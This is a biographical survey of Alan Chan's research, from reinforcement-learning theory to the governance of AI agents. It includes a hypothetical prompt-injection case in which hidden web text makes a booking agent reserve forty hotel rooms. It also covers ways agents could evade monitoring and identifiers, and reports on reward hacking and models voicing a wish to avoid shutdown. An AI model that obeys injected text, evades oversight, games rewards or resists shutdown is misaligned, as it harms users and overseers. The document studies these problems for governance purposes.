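# Alan Chan: from reinforcement learning to the governance of AI agents

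## Career outline and reinforcement learning research in Alberta

Alan Chan is a machine learning researcher who works on the governance of AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals by acting in the world with little step-by-step human instruction. His personal website, *Alan Chan*, lists a BSc in mathematics (2018) and an MSc in computing science (2020) from the University of Alberta in Edmonton, and a PhD in computer science (2024) from the Université de Montréal. He did the doctorate at Mila, the Quebec AI Institute, a machine learning research centre in Montreal, and turned to AI safety during those years. According to *Alan Chan*, a third-party profile on The Org, he joined the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit that researches AI policy, in October 2023, about a year before he finished the PhD. GovAI's own page, *Alan Chan*, lists him as a Senior Research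 Fellow. His later work draws on AI alignment and AI governance. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend for them. AI governance is the study and design of the laws, standards and institutions that people use to steer how AI develops and who uses it for what.

His research began with something much narrower: a single step inside the algorithms by which a program learns from reward.

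### Policies, values and greedification

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. At each step the program, called the agent, is in some state s, such as a position in a maze. It takes an action a, receives a reward and enters a new state. Its policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent tries to maximize the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γ^k for a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the expected return from that state under the agent's policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. Reward is only a stand-in for what the designer wants. In his master's thesis, *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization*,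 Chan (2020) called the view of goals as reward maximization "not uncontroversial" but adopted it for the mathematics it permits.

Policy iteration is the textbook way to find a good policy. It alternates between evaluation, which computes Q for the current policy, and greedification, which changes the policy to take the action with the highest Q in every state. Switch-Stay, a two-state environment Chan used in his experiments, is small enough to work through by hand. In state 0, staying gives a reward of 1, while switching gives −1 and leads to state 1. In state 1, staying gives 2, while switching gives 0 and leads back to state 0. With γ = 0.9, an agent that always stays has an expected return of 10 from state 0 and 20 from state 1. Switching out of state 0 is worth −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17, which is more than 10, so one round of policy iteration finds the best policy, which is to switch in state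 0 and stay in state 1.

A classical theorem guarantees that the greedy policy is at least as good as the one it replaces, but a neural network can rarely match the greedy policy exactly. The same parameters set the probabilities in all states, so a correction in one state disturbs others, and the network may be unable to represent the exact greedy policy. With continuous actions, such as the torque on a robot's joint, even finding the best action requires solving an optimization problem in every state. Q is also usually an estimate, so the action that maximizes it can be the wrong one. Practical algorithms therefore greedify approximately, by moving the policy a small step towards some better target.

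The target Chan studied is the Boltzmann distribution, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ). When the temperature τ is near zero, almost all the probability goes to the best action, and when τ is high, the distribution is nearly uniform. The choice is principled because the Boltzmann distribution is exactly the greedy policy when the agent also earns a bonus of τ times the entropy of its policy (a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability). Adopting it in every state guarantees improvement in the entropy-regularized return, which includes this bonus.

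### Two ways to measure the distance to the target

Nudging a policy π towards the Boltzmann target B requires a measure of the distance between them, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions p and q, this is KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)), with an integral in place of the sum for continuous actions. It is zero only when p and q are the same, and its value depends on their order. The reverse KL is KL(π‖B), and the forward KL is KL(B‖π). Researchers had used both, mostly the reverse, but had not systematically compared them for greedification, which was the subject of Chan's thesis.

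Chan compiled the thesis from a NeurIPS 2020 submission he wrote with Sungsu Lim and his supervisor, Martha White. According to the preface, Lim described entropy-regularized value functions, produced and analyzed the heatmaps, and ran the continuous-action control experiments. White wrote parts of the introduction and the discussion of how to weight states, made general suggestions and modified one proof. Hugo Silva helped check the proofs, and Chan states that the rest is his own work. Chan, Silva and colleagues (2021) then extended the work under the same title, *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization*, with a stronger main theorem and a maze experiment. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) published the article as Chan, Silva and colleagues (2022). It has six authors and no statement of who contributed what, so the additions can only be credited to the group.

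Minimising the forward and reverse KL divergences gives the same policy if the policy can match the target exactly, but different policies if it cannot. For example, the two results differ if the target has two narrow peaks of equal weight, at −0.5 and 0.5, and the policy can only be a single bell curve. The forward KL weights the mismatch by the target's probabilities, so it becomes huge wherever the target has mass and the policy has almost none. The best bell curve must therefore cover both peaks. It is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.5, and it puts much of its probability on the bad actions between the peaks. This is called mean-seeking behaviour. The reverse KL weights the mismatch by the policy's own probabilities, so it penalises putting probability where the target has almost none much more than it penalises ignoring a peak. The best bell curve therefore settles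 on one peak, which is called mode-seeking behaviour. The danger is that gradient descent may settle on the lower peak when the peaks differ in height.

Most working algorithms use the reverse KL, whether or not their inventors thought in these terms. The reverse KL multiplied by τ equals minus the expected action value, minus τ times the entropy, plus a constant that the policy cannot affect. As τ goes to zero, only the expected action value remains, and an ordinary actor-critic method follows its gradient. In such a method, the policy (the "actor") learns from an estimate of Q (the "critic"). An actor-critic update is therefore a reverse-KL greedification step at zero temperature. Chan and colleagues place the widely used algorithms TRPO, PPO and DDPG in the same category, and soft actor-critic in the reverse category with entropy. They list far fewer forward-KL algorithms, partly because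 a forward-KL step calls for actions drawn from the Boltzmann target, which takes a lot of computation, though the agent can instead draw actions from its own policy and reweight them.

### What each divergence guarantees

The central theorem of the article is an identity:

gain in entropy-regularized return = τ/(1−γ) × average reduction in reverse KL

The regularized return rises if and only if the average reverse KL falls. This average weights each state by its discounted frequency under the new policy, and the KL for both the old and new policies is measured against the Boltzmann target built from the old policy's action values.

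A single state with two actions makes the identity easy to check. Let Q = (1, 0), τ = 1 and γ = 0, so the target is roughly (0.731, 0.269). The reverse KL is 0.1201 for a policy of (0.5, 0.5) and 0.0024 for a policy of (0.7, 0.3), a drop of 0.1177. The regularized return, which is the expected reward plus the entropy, is 0.5 + 0.6931 = 1.1931 for the first policy and 0.7 + 0.6109 = 1.3109 for the second, a rise of 0.1177 (up to rounding).

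With only one state, the theorem is close to a tautology, because the reverse KL is then the best achievable regularized return minus the actual one, divided by τ. The theorem is more useful with many states. Changing the policy then alters which states the agent reaches and what every action there is worth, but the old action values are still enough to account for the whole gain. Earlier work on soft actor-critic had proved improvement when the policy minimizes the reverse KL in every state. Chan and colleagues require only a reduction on average, which is much closer to what a network trained by gradient descent can achieve.

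The average is over states that the new policy will visit, but the algorithm has data from the old one. The article gives a bound that uses the old policy's states instead, provided that the new policy stays close to the old one in every state. The bound includes a penalty that grows with the permitted change and with the largest possible value, so large returns require small steps. The reduction in reverse KL must also outweigh any errors in Q. The guarantee is for the regularized return, so at a high temperature a policy can "improve" by becoming more random while it collects less reward.

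(Anyone who consults the thesis should know that its lemma on the difference between two policies prints the KL term with a plus sign. The thesis's own derivation gives a minus, as the article has it, and the conclusion about reverse KL survives the correction.)

No such guarantee holds for the forward KL. The article's counterexample has one state and two actions, with rewards of −1 and +1. The old policy nearly always takes the good action and the new policy usually takes the bad one, but the forward KL falls all the same. The reason is the logarithm. The Boltzmann target keeps some probability on the bad action, and as the old policy's probability for that action shrinks towards zero, its forward KL grows without limit. Chan and colleagues leave the two probabilities as symbols. With τ = 1 and γ = 0 the target puts 0.119 on the bad action, and the following values do the job:

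| | Probability of the bad action | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Regularized return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 0.000001 | 1.28 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| New policy | 0.8 | 1.08 | 1.23 | −0.10 |

The new policy is closer to the target in forward KL but performs very badly. The reverse KL rises by 1.10, exactly the amount by which the regularized return drops.

The counterexample in the thesis is harder to dismiss than one involving a policy with a one-in-a-million chance of erring, because its policies are not extreme. The agent passes through two states with three actions each, and in the second state the rewards are −2, 0 and 1. The old policy picks uniformly. The new one takes a little probability from the middle action and splits it equally between the best and the worst, giving 3/8, 2/8 and 3/8. Expected reward in that state drops from −1/3 to −3/8, and entropy drops as well. Yet the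 forward KL also decreases for any temperature below about 1.23, because the target has most of its weight on the best action and very little on the worst. The article proves a stronger theorem, since its counterexample works at every temperature, but the thesis gives better reason to think that the problem could arise in practice.

A large enough reduction in the forward KL does guarantee improvement, since reducing it to zero makes the policy equal to the target. Chan and colleagues derived a sufficient reduction and computed it for random problems with five actions. At many temperatures, it was close to the maximum possible reduction. They describe the bound as very conservative, so it gives little idea of how often forward-KL steps fail to improve the policy.

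### Experiments

The experiments start with problems small enough to remove every source of error except the choice of divergence. The first is a bandit, a problem with a single state, in which the action is a number between −1 and 1. The reward has a peak of height 1 at −0.5 and a peak of height 1.5 at 0.5, and is practically zero in between. The policy is a single bell curve, so it cannot match the two-peaked target. The team mapped each divergence over all combinations of mean and standard deviation at five temperatures. The forward KL had one minimum, which gradient descent is very likely to find. The reverse KL had two, one for each peak, so a run may settle on the lower peak. But as the temperature rose, the forward KL's minimum moved towards 0, where there is almost no reward, at a lower temperature than the reverse KL's best minimum did.

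So the forward KL is easier to minimize, but its minimum may be a worse policy. The same trade-off appeared in Switch-Stay, which has more than one state. The researchers replaced its two actions with a continuous one, where positive numbers meant "switch" and the rest meant "stay". At each temperature, they trained 1,000 policies for 500 gradient steps using the true action values. Reverse-KL runs converged slightly faster and generally ended nearer the best policy, though some got stuck at poor policies when the temperature was zero. Forward-KL runs ended with more random policies. When the researchers replaced exact integration with 10 or 500 sampled actions, the ranking became less clear. The reverse-KL runs scattered, some to bad solutions that had not appeared before, while the forward-KL runs hardly changed. With discrete actions, the two KLs did not differ significantly.

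Chan and colleagues built a maze to test whether a policy that commits slowly explores better. A misleading exit near the start gave a reward of 1,000 and ended the episode, while the real exit, farther away, gave 100,000. Ordinary steps carried a penalty of 1 and collisions a penalty of 10. The agents were now neural networks that had to learn their action values, and the researchers measured how often they reached the real exit in 500,000 steps, with 30 runs per setting. They conclude that the forward KL explored more and was a little less sensitive to temperature. In longer runs at temperatures of 10 and 100, the reverse-KL agents went to the misleading exit more often and the real one less often than the forward-KL agents. At 1,000, the curves were very similar. This is decent evidence for the exploration hypothesis, but it comes from one maze with a trap designed for the purpose, and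 the forward-KL policies were still highly random after two million steps. A separate maze with discrete actions again showed no real difference.

The team then compared the two divergences on standard benchmarks: four continuous-control tasks (Pendulum, Reacher, Swimmer and HalfCheetah), three discrete-action tasks from OpenAI Gym, and five simplified Atari games. They tested a range of learning rates and temperatures for each divergence, with 30 runs per combination. The divergences performed almost identically on discrete actions and differed only minimally on continuous ones, where temperature and learning rate mattered far more.

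Chan and colleagues' explanation is that action values in these benchmarks mostly have a single peak, so a bell curve can approximate the Boltzmann target well. When a policy can match its target, the same policy minimizes both divergences. This explanation fits the theory and the discrete-action results, since the usual policy for discrete actions can put probability on several separate actions. It remains a conjecture because the team did not measure the shape of the action values. A direct test would use benchmarks that call for policies with several peaks, which the team proposes as a next step, along with policy shapes more flexible than the bell curve. They recommend neither divergence over the other. For someone tuning an agent on similar tasks, the results suggest that changing the direction of the KL divergence is unlikely to improve performance much.

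### Evaluation and its inverse: work with Richard Sutton

Chan also worked on policy evaluation, the other half of policy iteration, with Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, and Sutton's colleagues at Alberta. *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis, Chan and colleagues, 2019) addresses a long-standing instability in temporal difference learning. The paper lists Chan under both the university and Huawei Technologies Canada, where he was an intern from May 2019 to January 2020, according to The Org.

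Temporal-difference (TD) learning moves its estimate of a state's value towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Each estimate is therefore based partly on another estimate. If the agent also approximates values, for example with a neural network, and trains on data from a policy other than the one it is evaluating, errors can compound and grow without bound. RL researchers call the combination of these three conditions the deadly triad.

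The fixed-horizon method breaks the loop by learning a separate value function for the rewards of the next one step, the next two steps, and so on up to some horizon H. The function for horizon h learns from the function for h−1, never from itself, and the function for horizon 0 is zero by definition. The one-step predictions therefore have a fixed target from the start. Once they settle, the two-step predictions have a fixed target too, and so on up to H. Using a finite horizon need not lose much accuracy. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, a horizon of 50 steps comes within about 0.05 of an infinite-horizon value that can be as large as 10.

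The method requires H value functions instead of one, which is why Sutton, who described the general procedure in 1988, did not test it then. De Asis and colleagues point out that a computer can update the functions in parallel. When the agent only has to predict, it can also learn just every tenth horizon and add up the rewards in between, which for H = 100 cuts the work from 100 operations per step to 19. This shortcut does not work when the agent must also choose actions, at least without further approximation, because each horizon has its own best action and the agent needs all of them. The paper's convergence proof for control with linear approximation also assumes that the policy used to gather the data stays fixed, which is not true of an agent that acts on what it learns.

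*Inverse Policy Evaluation for Value-based Sequential Decision-making* (2020), by Chan, Kristopher De Asis and Sutton, proposes an alternative to greedification. Acting greedily on a value function makes sense if the values belong to an actual policy, because the greedy policy then improves on it. But approximate methods can produce values that belong to no policy. Inverse policy evaluation solves for a policy that would plausibly have produced the values, and the agent follows that policy instead of choosing the action with the highest value.

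## The move to AI safety in Montreal and Cambridge

Chan started his PhD at Mila in September 2020, according to The Org, advised by the machine learning researcher Nicolas Le Roux. His undated student profile at Mila lists his main interests as aligning AI with human values and AI governance, and leaves out reinforcement learning. He began researching these subjects during two stays away from Montreal. In the summer of 2022 he was a fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which looks for ways to reduce suffering in the long-term future. From October 2022 to May 2023 he worked in Cambridge with David Krueger, then an assistant professor there.

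These months also come from The Org, but first-hand pages support the order of events. An earlier GovAI biography mentions both stays. *Apply to CLR as a researcher or summer research fellow!* (Chi, 2022) offered fellows nine weeks to work on their own project with a CLR researcher as mentor. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund lists a $12,321 grant to Chan, awarded in October 2022, for a four-month visit to Cambridge. Krueger probably became his second adviser later. The notes to Machine Learning Street Talk's *#94* (2022), a podcast episode with Chan released that December, name only Le Roux, while Chan's profile at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, names both.

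The grant was for testing language models for non-myopia, the ability to trade short-term gains for long-term ones. The best policy in Switch-Stay, the two-state problem from his master's thesis, is a harmless example, since the agent takes a loss now for higher rewards later. The funders worried that a future system could use the same ability to carry out a long-term deceptive plan. They hoped early examples would help build agreement among academics about extreme risks.

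### Chan's reasons

Chan explains his reasons most fully in his profile at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The page is undated, but it lists him at Mila and describes the non-myopia work, so it probably reflects his views around the time of the Cambridge visit.

Chan started from a concern for humanity's welfare and potential. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, would probably be the most transformative technology ever developed. He reasoned that because intelligence made humans dominant, a misaligned system with more of it would probably outcompete them. Even aligned systems could cause a catastrophe, for instance by coming into conflict with one another. He thought AGI was likely this century, perhaps within a couple of decades, that it was unlikely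 to be aligned by default, and that alignment research was not keeping pace. But he also thought the problem was tractable, because the field was young and the major actors might be able to coordinate.

A second chain of reasoning explains why he chose to evaluate language models:

1. AGI will probably be a language model or a system built on one, because language is so useful for getting things done, from persuading people to running programs.
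2. The chance of AGI before 2035 is over 30%. Chan thought that scaling was probably the main thing still required, and deferred in part to Ajeya Cotra's "bioanchors" report, which forecasts AI timelines from estimates of the computation that brains and evolution have used. He also had an intuition that the gap between the text generators of 2012 and those of his day was about as big as the gap that remained.
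3. No solution to alignment is on track for 2035. His bar for a solution was high: near-certainty that an AI will try to do what its overseer intends.
4. The most feasible course is therefore to build evaluations that convince people that models are dangerous and alignment is hard, so that society can hold back certain systems until it knows whether alignment is solvable.

He wanted the evaluations to produce a "warning shot", a result alarming enough to show policymakers and other important actors that they must coordinate at once. He also wanted a threshold metric, such as a given amount of non-myopia, that the key parties would agree on beforehand and above which nobody would deploy the model.

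The argument depends most on its fourth step, which has the least support. Chan cites nuclear and biological weapons as precedents, but states restricted those weapons after building them, whereas he was asking developers to hold back beforehand. A warning shot also requires the dangerous trait to be measurable in models that are still too weak to do much harm.

In a November 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 38.1), Chan said he had "a lot of uncertainty" about how fast capabilities would improve and whether they would plateau. This is compatible with the earlier estimate, since a 30% chance leaves much open. But the case for evaluations had relied on AGI arriving soon, whereas by 2024 he was looking for measures that people with very different expectations could accept.

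It is unclear how Chan, a specialist in policy optimization, came to hold these views. In his statement, he gives arguments for them but mentions no event or person that changed his mind. The podcast notes from 2022 link to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and to François Chollet's essay against an intelligence explosion, but references for a 14-minute conversation are poor evidence of what persuaded him. Krueger may have influenced his turn to governance. On his Future of Life Institute page, Krueger calls advanced AI an unprecedented coordination challenge in which technical research is unlikely to be decisive. On AXRP, Chan said he had turned to governance one and a half to two years earlier, a period that overlaps with his Cambridge visit, but he did not connect the two.

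Chan's interests in these years ranged from global inequality to forecasting. He wrote *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* (2021) with Chinasa Okolo, Zachary Terner and Angelina Wang. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarizes the paper as arguing that bringing more people from the Global South into datasets and research labs has limited effect unless power is also redistributed. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) deals with forecasts that affect the outcomes they predict. Researchers normally reward forecasters with a "strictly proper" scoring rule, under which forecasters get the best expected score by reporting honestly. Chan showed that such rules can fail when the forecaster can influence the outcome.

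*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), a later work on the same problem, illustrates the failure with an example. An event has a 50% chance under one decision and a 25% chance under another, and the forecaster's score is minus the squared error. An honest forecaster expects a score of −0.25 if the first decision is taken, but could raise the expected score to −0.21 by falsely reporting 40% for both decisions, which brings about the second.

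### Testing language models for cooperativeness

The CLR paper, *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, came out in March 2023. Chan, Maxime Riché and Jesse Clifton wanted to know how models would behave if people relied on them in negotiations and conflicts. Chan devised the method with Clifton, collected and analysed the data, and wrote much of the paper. Riché ran most of the benchmarks.

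What counts as good advice in a conflict depends on the exact incentives, so the team needed many varied scenarios with a known structure. They used four games:

- In the dictator game, one party divides something and the other must accept.
- In the ultimatum game, the receiver can refuse. Here a refusal cost only the receiver, because the team struggled to find convincing reasons why the proposer's share would vanish too.
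- In the punishment game, a wronged party chooses a harsh, proportionate or lenient response.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

Textbooks define the prisoner's dilemma by four payoffs, ranked T > R > P > S. A player gets T for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. Stories turned out to be hard to write around numbers, so the team replaced the payoffs with three conditions: both sides prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, each prefers to defect whatever the other does, and whatever one side gains by defecting comes at the other's expense. Crowdworkers had to explain in words why their story met each condition. One wrote about a civil war between the east and west coasts of the United States.

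The researchers checked and repaired the human-written scenarios themselves. They also had text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model from OpenAI, write 1,200 more, and paid three contractors to vet them. Then they rechecked 20 scenarios per game to see how often they disagreed with the contractors' majority verdicts.

| Game | Human-written, kept | Model-written, kept | Contractors' error rate on recheck |
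|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator and ultimatum | 101 of 118 | 115 of 400 | 28% |
| Punishment | 94 of 99 | 294 of 400 | 30% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 46 of 80 | 136 of 400 | 85% |

The two "kept" columns are not comparable because only the human-written scenarios were edited. In an earlier batch, crowdworkers judged both kinds and rejected 64% of the human-written dictator and ultimatum scenarios and about 80% of the model-written ones. People found the prisoner's dilemma hard as well. Many of their attempts described other games, such as chicken, and more than half of the attempts the team kept needed changes to at least 30% of the text.

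The team then turned the scenarios into multiple-choice questions for the GPT-3 family and for UnifiedQA, a question-answering model. Among the GPT-3 models that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, larger ones more often recommended equal splits, proportionate punishments, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and refusing a stingy offer. The other models' answers changed little with size. "Conventionally fair" describes these results better than "cooperative", which Chan and colleagues define elsewhere in the paper as maximizing social welfare. By that definition, the cooperative move in their ultimatum game is to accept even an unfair offer.

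The most telling result was that the answers did not differ significantly between scenarios describing a single encounter and those describing an endlessly repeated one, though this distinction should matter a great deal to anyone reasoning about incentives. When the researchers told the largest model to play a game theorist, it cooperated much less and shared equally much less often. They took this as evidence that the model understood game theory, but it could also mean that the model had picked up how game theorists usually talk.

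The model text-davinci-003 initially gave cooperative advice in 29 of 36 dialogues, and it changed its recommendation in only 12 when the researchers argued against it. It sometimes kept its recommendation even after they described the other party as an enemy. The researchers thought that an adviser should not give way to every bad argument, but should respond to evidence that the other party is untrustworthy.

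The prisoner's dilemma results are the least reliable, because the model wrote 136 of the 182 scenarios and the vetting of those scenarios was unreliable. This is a problem for the idea of a threshold metric, which is useful only if the parties trust the test. The study is also dated, because its models are several generations old and evaluators now commonly judge how a model acts over many steps in a simulated setting, often among other agents.

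### What makes a system more agentic

The Cambridge collaboration produced a paper with a much wider scope, *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), on the harms to expect as AI systems act more on their own. The paper has 22 authors and credits Chan, Krueger and Tegan Maharaj of the University of Toronto with the major contributions to its direction and framing.

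Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree and name four characteristics that tend to increase it, especially in combination. To illustrate, they compare compiling a literature review using a search engine with compiling one using a system that needs only the topic. WebGPT, an OpenAI language model that could browse the web, could already do some of this. They describe the contrast in a few lines, and the table breaks it down by characteristic.

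| Characteristic | The degree to which a system… | Search engine | Automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | achieves a goal without instructions on how | The user picks the queries, the papers and the notes to keep | The user gives only the topic |
| Directness of impact | affects the world with no human in between | The user reads each result and decides what to do next | The system searches, selects and writes alone, though a person reads the result |
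| Goal-directedness | acts as if built to achieve a quantifiable objective | It ranks pages for one query | It works towards a whole review, which its designers could score |
| Long-term planning | makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead | It needs no plan beyond the current query | Each search can build on what the earlier ones found |

Chan and colleagues do not consider autonomy sufficient for agency. A factory robot can run for weeks without an operator, but they deny it agency because it works within strict confines and affects only the product it is making. Their account is easy to apply when one system is ahead on every characteristic, but it gives no way to weigh one characteristic against another. It therefore cannot rank a system that plans far ahead but only gives advice against one that acts directly on simple rules. They left the development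 of metrics to later work.

They expected agency to grow because companies and armed forces would benefit from it, researchers would gain prestige, and there was little regulation to prevent it. They thought it might also emerge unplanned as models became more capable. Scaling up existing methods would probably produce noticeably more agentic systems, they argued, though they did not claim that systems far more agentic than those already in development would come soon. Their forecast of more agentic systems has held up. By 2026, software agents were common enough that *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which cites the paper, could study how developers supervise them.

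### The harms it foresees

Some harms build up from decisions that look trivial individually. Chan and colleagues point to evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have helped raise rents across the United States. They worry more about recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning, which large platforms were already using. A system that maximizes engagement over a long period has an incentive to change what its users want, because users with more predictable tastes are easier to keep engaged.

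Other harms concern power. People might hand over one social function after another, each time for a sensible reason, until they can no longer follow or correct the decisions that govern them. Power might also become concentrated among what the sociologists Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade call the "coding elite", the developers, executives, investors and professors who control the algorithms. Chan and colleagues thought large companies would probably benefit most, because few others have the resources needed for scaling.

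The last group of harms comes from behaviour that nobody intended. A program trained to score points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle off the course, collecting points and never finishing the race. This is called reward hacking, and more capable models can be better at it because they find more loopholes. A system might also seek money or influence because these help with almost any goal. The evidence for this was thin in 2023. More reinforcement learning had made a language model more likely to express such aims, including a wish to avoid shutdown, but Chan and colleagues warned that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

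### Responsibility, and two audiences

Critics of this vocabulary argue that calling software an agent lets its makers avoid responsibility. They consider AI agency a myth that hides the people who design the systems and the often badly paid workers who make them possible, and that encourages the public to think AI came about without human choices.

Chan and colleagues accept the concern but reject the conclusion. Agency in their sense carries no moral responsibility, which stays with people, much as the law can hold an employer liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. They add that developers do not fully control what machine learning systems do, and that people who rule out machine agency in principle will fail to notice when they are giving up their own agency. This answers the charge that the concept excuses anyone. It does less to show that the right people will be held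 responsible, because the employer comparison works only if someone can identify the employer.

A related objection is that planning for more agentic systems makes them seem inevitable. The reply is that people can campaign to ban a technology and still prepare in case the campaign fails.

The group deliberately chose to present the paper at FAccT, the main conference for research on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in computing, where much of the work concerns harm that existing systems do to marginalized people. AI safety researchers have tended to worry about losing control of future systems. Chan and colleagues discussed reward hacking and power-seeking, both common topics in the safety literature, alongside rent-setting and concentrated corporate power, and treated the loss of human control as a question of who governs whom. This gave readers who distrusted talk of superintelligence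 a way into AI safety. It also suited Chan, whose GovAI biography later listed "bridging AI safety and AI ethics" among his interests.

The remedies also draw on both the ethics and safety traditions. Audits and standard documentation for models come from ethics. Limits on computing power, which would slow the growth of agency, are closer to safety. The group acknowledged that tracking the use of computing power would pose serious privacy risks. They also suggested a limit on agency itself, above which a system could be barred from sectors such as finance, health care and the military. This limit resembles the threshold metric in Chan's Future of Life Institute statement, but applies to agency instead of non-myopia.

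## Identifying and tracking AI agents in the doctoral thesis and first GovAI papers

Two of the three articles in Chan's doctoral thesis came out after he joined GovAI in October 2023. In the thesis, *Technical methods for governing AI agents*, he moved on from policy optimization. It opens with the paper on harms from increasingly agentic systems, then compares ways of finding out how people use agents, and ends with a specification for agent IDs. Chan explains in the abstract that the risks were highly uncertain, so someone had to find out more about them, but that work on some remedies had to start at the same time because they would otherwise take too long to prepare. Standards, for instance, take years to spread.

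Chan probably defended his thesis in November or December 2024. His website dates the PhD to that year, and The Org has his time as a PhD student ending that November. In an AXRP interview published the same month, he said he was "about to defend in the next few months", which sounds more like 2025, but he had recorded the interview earlier, at a workshop. The 2024 date on his website could also be the year he submitted the thesis.

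Markus Anderljung, a colleague at GovAI, co-authored both later thesis articles and the paper on agent infrastructure that followed them.

### Three ways of watching an agent

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) defines "visibility" as information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how. Anderljung and Lennart Heim jointly supervised the work. The paper concentrates on agents already in use, because tests before release cannot show what users will later add, such as new tools or a longer memory. Some harms also appear only after release. For example, an agent that screened, interviewed and hired a company's staff for years could introduce a bias that nobody would notice in any single decision.

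A hypothetical booking helps compare the group's three measures. A traveller asks an agent to find a hotel room for a conference. On a travel-deals site, the agent reads instructions that an attacker has hidden in the page's ordinary content, an attack called prompt injection. The agent then reserves forty rooms at a small hotel. The traveller refuses to pay, and the hotel, which has turned other guests away, wants compensation from somebody.

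The company that runs the agent for the traveller, called the deployer, can see all of the agent's inputs and outputs, so all three measures begin with the deployer.

An agent identifier is a marker that the deployer attaches to an agent's outputs. It could be a watermark in an image, or a line of text in a booking request sent through a hotel's API, the interface that lets other programs use its booking system. The hotel would see the marker, and the bank, a regulator or other agents might see it too. The simplest marker shows only that some agent is involved, while a unique one identifies the particular agent and can carry an "agent card" listing, for example, its test results, tools and user. But users can remove watermarks, and an agent can avoid the API by clicking through the hotel's website as a person would.

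Real-time monitoring automatically checks an agent's actions as they happen. The deployer or the hotel's booking service could run these checks, and either might have stopped a request for forty rooms until the traveller confirmed it. Nobody else needs to see the data, and the monitor doesn't need to store it, which matters to businesses that want to keep their data private. But a monitor catches only what it can recognise immediately. If forty agents booked one room each, a monitor that checks each agent separately would not flag the bookings, so Chan and colleagues suggest using identifiers to combine activity across agents.

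The deployer and the services each keep activity logs, which investigators, regulators or researchers can examine later. The hotel's log would contain forty requests. The deployer's could also contain the hidden text and the point at which the agent's behaviour changed, which could help to distinguish a hijacked agent from a careless user. Logs can also be incomplete, because some deployers offer business customers a service without logging, and records expire. A user can also start a new agent with the old one's memory, which splits the history between two records.

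The group wanted the amount of data collected to rise with the risk. An agent trading in financial markets might face monitoring at least as strict as a human trader's, while a regulator studying holiday bookings might need only totals. Privacy is still a serious problem. If an agent does most of a person's errands, its log is close to a diary, held by a company that a government can pressure. Chan and colleagues did not call for anyone to introduce the measures immediately. They built no prototype and did not measure how often evasion would succeed, so the paper is best read as a list of options and their drawbacks.

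### Agents outside the large providers

When someone downloads a model and runs an agent at home, the agent has no company acting as its deployer, so Chan and colleagues looked for other companies it would still depend on. One is the compute provider, which rents out the hardware for large operations. It could notice a customer running vast numbers of agents and ask for proof that the customer keeps track of them, but this would not cover a single agent on a laptop.

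But that agent still has to book its rooms somewhere. Services could refuse agents that lack an identifier from a trusted deployer, though this gives the agent's owner a reason to have it pose as a human. The hotel could respond by requiring identity documents or CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. Both work only as long as agents cannot forge or steal the documents or solve the puzzles.

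Either route would also concentrate power. A handful of companies dominate cloud computing, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. And if useful services accepted only agents from certified deployers, people would have to use those deployers, even if they kept extensive logs or their agents worked poorly in the user's language.

Chan and colleagues preferred to start with voluntary standards and free software that lets anyone add an identifier. Their model was Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites the certificates they need for HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic. They also suggested requiring identifiers only for risky services, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens, or having courts count the use of visibility measures in a user's favour when deciding liability. An identifier that anyone can get for free keeps the market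 open, but gives a business such as a hotel less information about whether to trust the agent.

### From an ID to a responsible party

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) worked out the identifier in detail in *IDs for AI Systems*. They chose to have each ID refer to an "instance", which is roughly one user's chat session, rather than to a model or company. Two sessions with the same model can behave very differently, for example because an attacker has hijacked only one of them. Similarly, an aircraft's tail number identifies one particular Boeing 747, although it can also lead to information about all 747s.

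An ID contains a unique identifier and a set of attributes. In the simplest version, the identifier has one part for the system and another for the instance. Chan and colleagues tentatively proposed three attributes:

- a system card, the developer's document on what the system can do and how it performed in tests
- a database of past incidents involving the system
- the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created

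Chan and his co-authors did not list the user's identity among the information to attach to an agent. They thought attaching it might be appropriate only where the stakes are high, such as when an agent interacts with critical infrastructure.

The deployer issues the ID, and whoever deals with the agent checks it. The hotel needs to know that nobody altered the ID on the way, that the deployer really issued it, and that this agent didn't copy it from another. Existing technology covers much of this: encrypted connections prevent tampering, digital signatures prove who issued the ID, and standards for recording the origin of images and text can tie it to a particular output. The hotel must also trust the deployer, and the attributes must be accurate, but the group set both problems aside. In their own example of inaccuracy, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating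 its system card, so a genuine ID could have led to outdated information.

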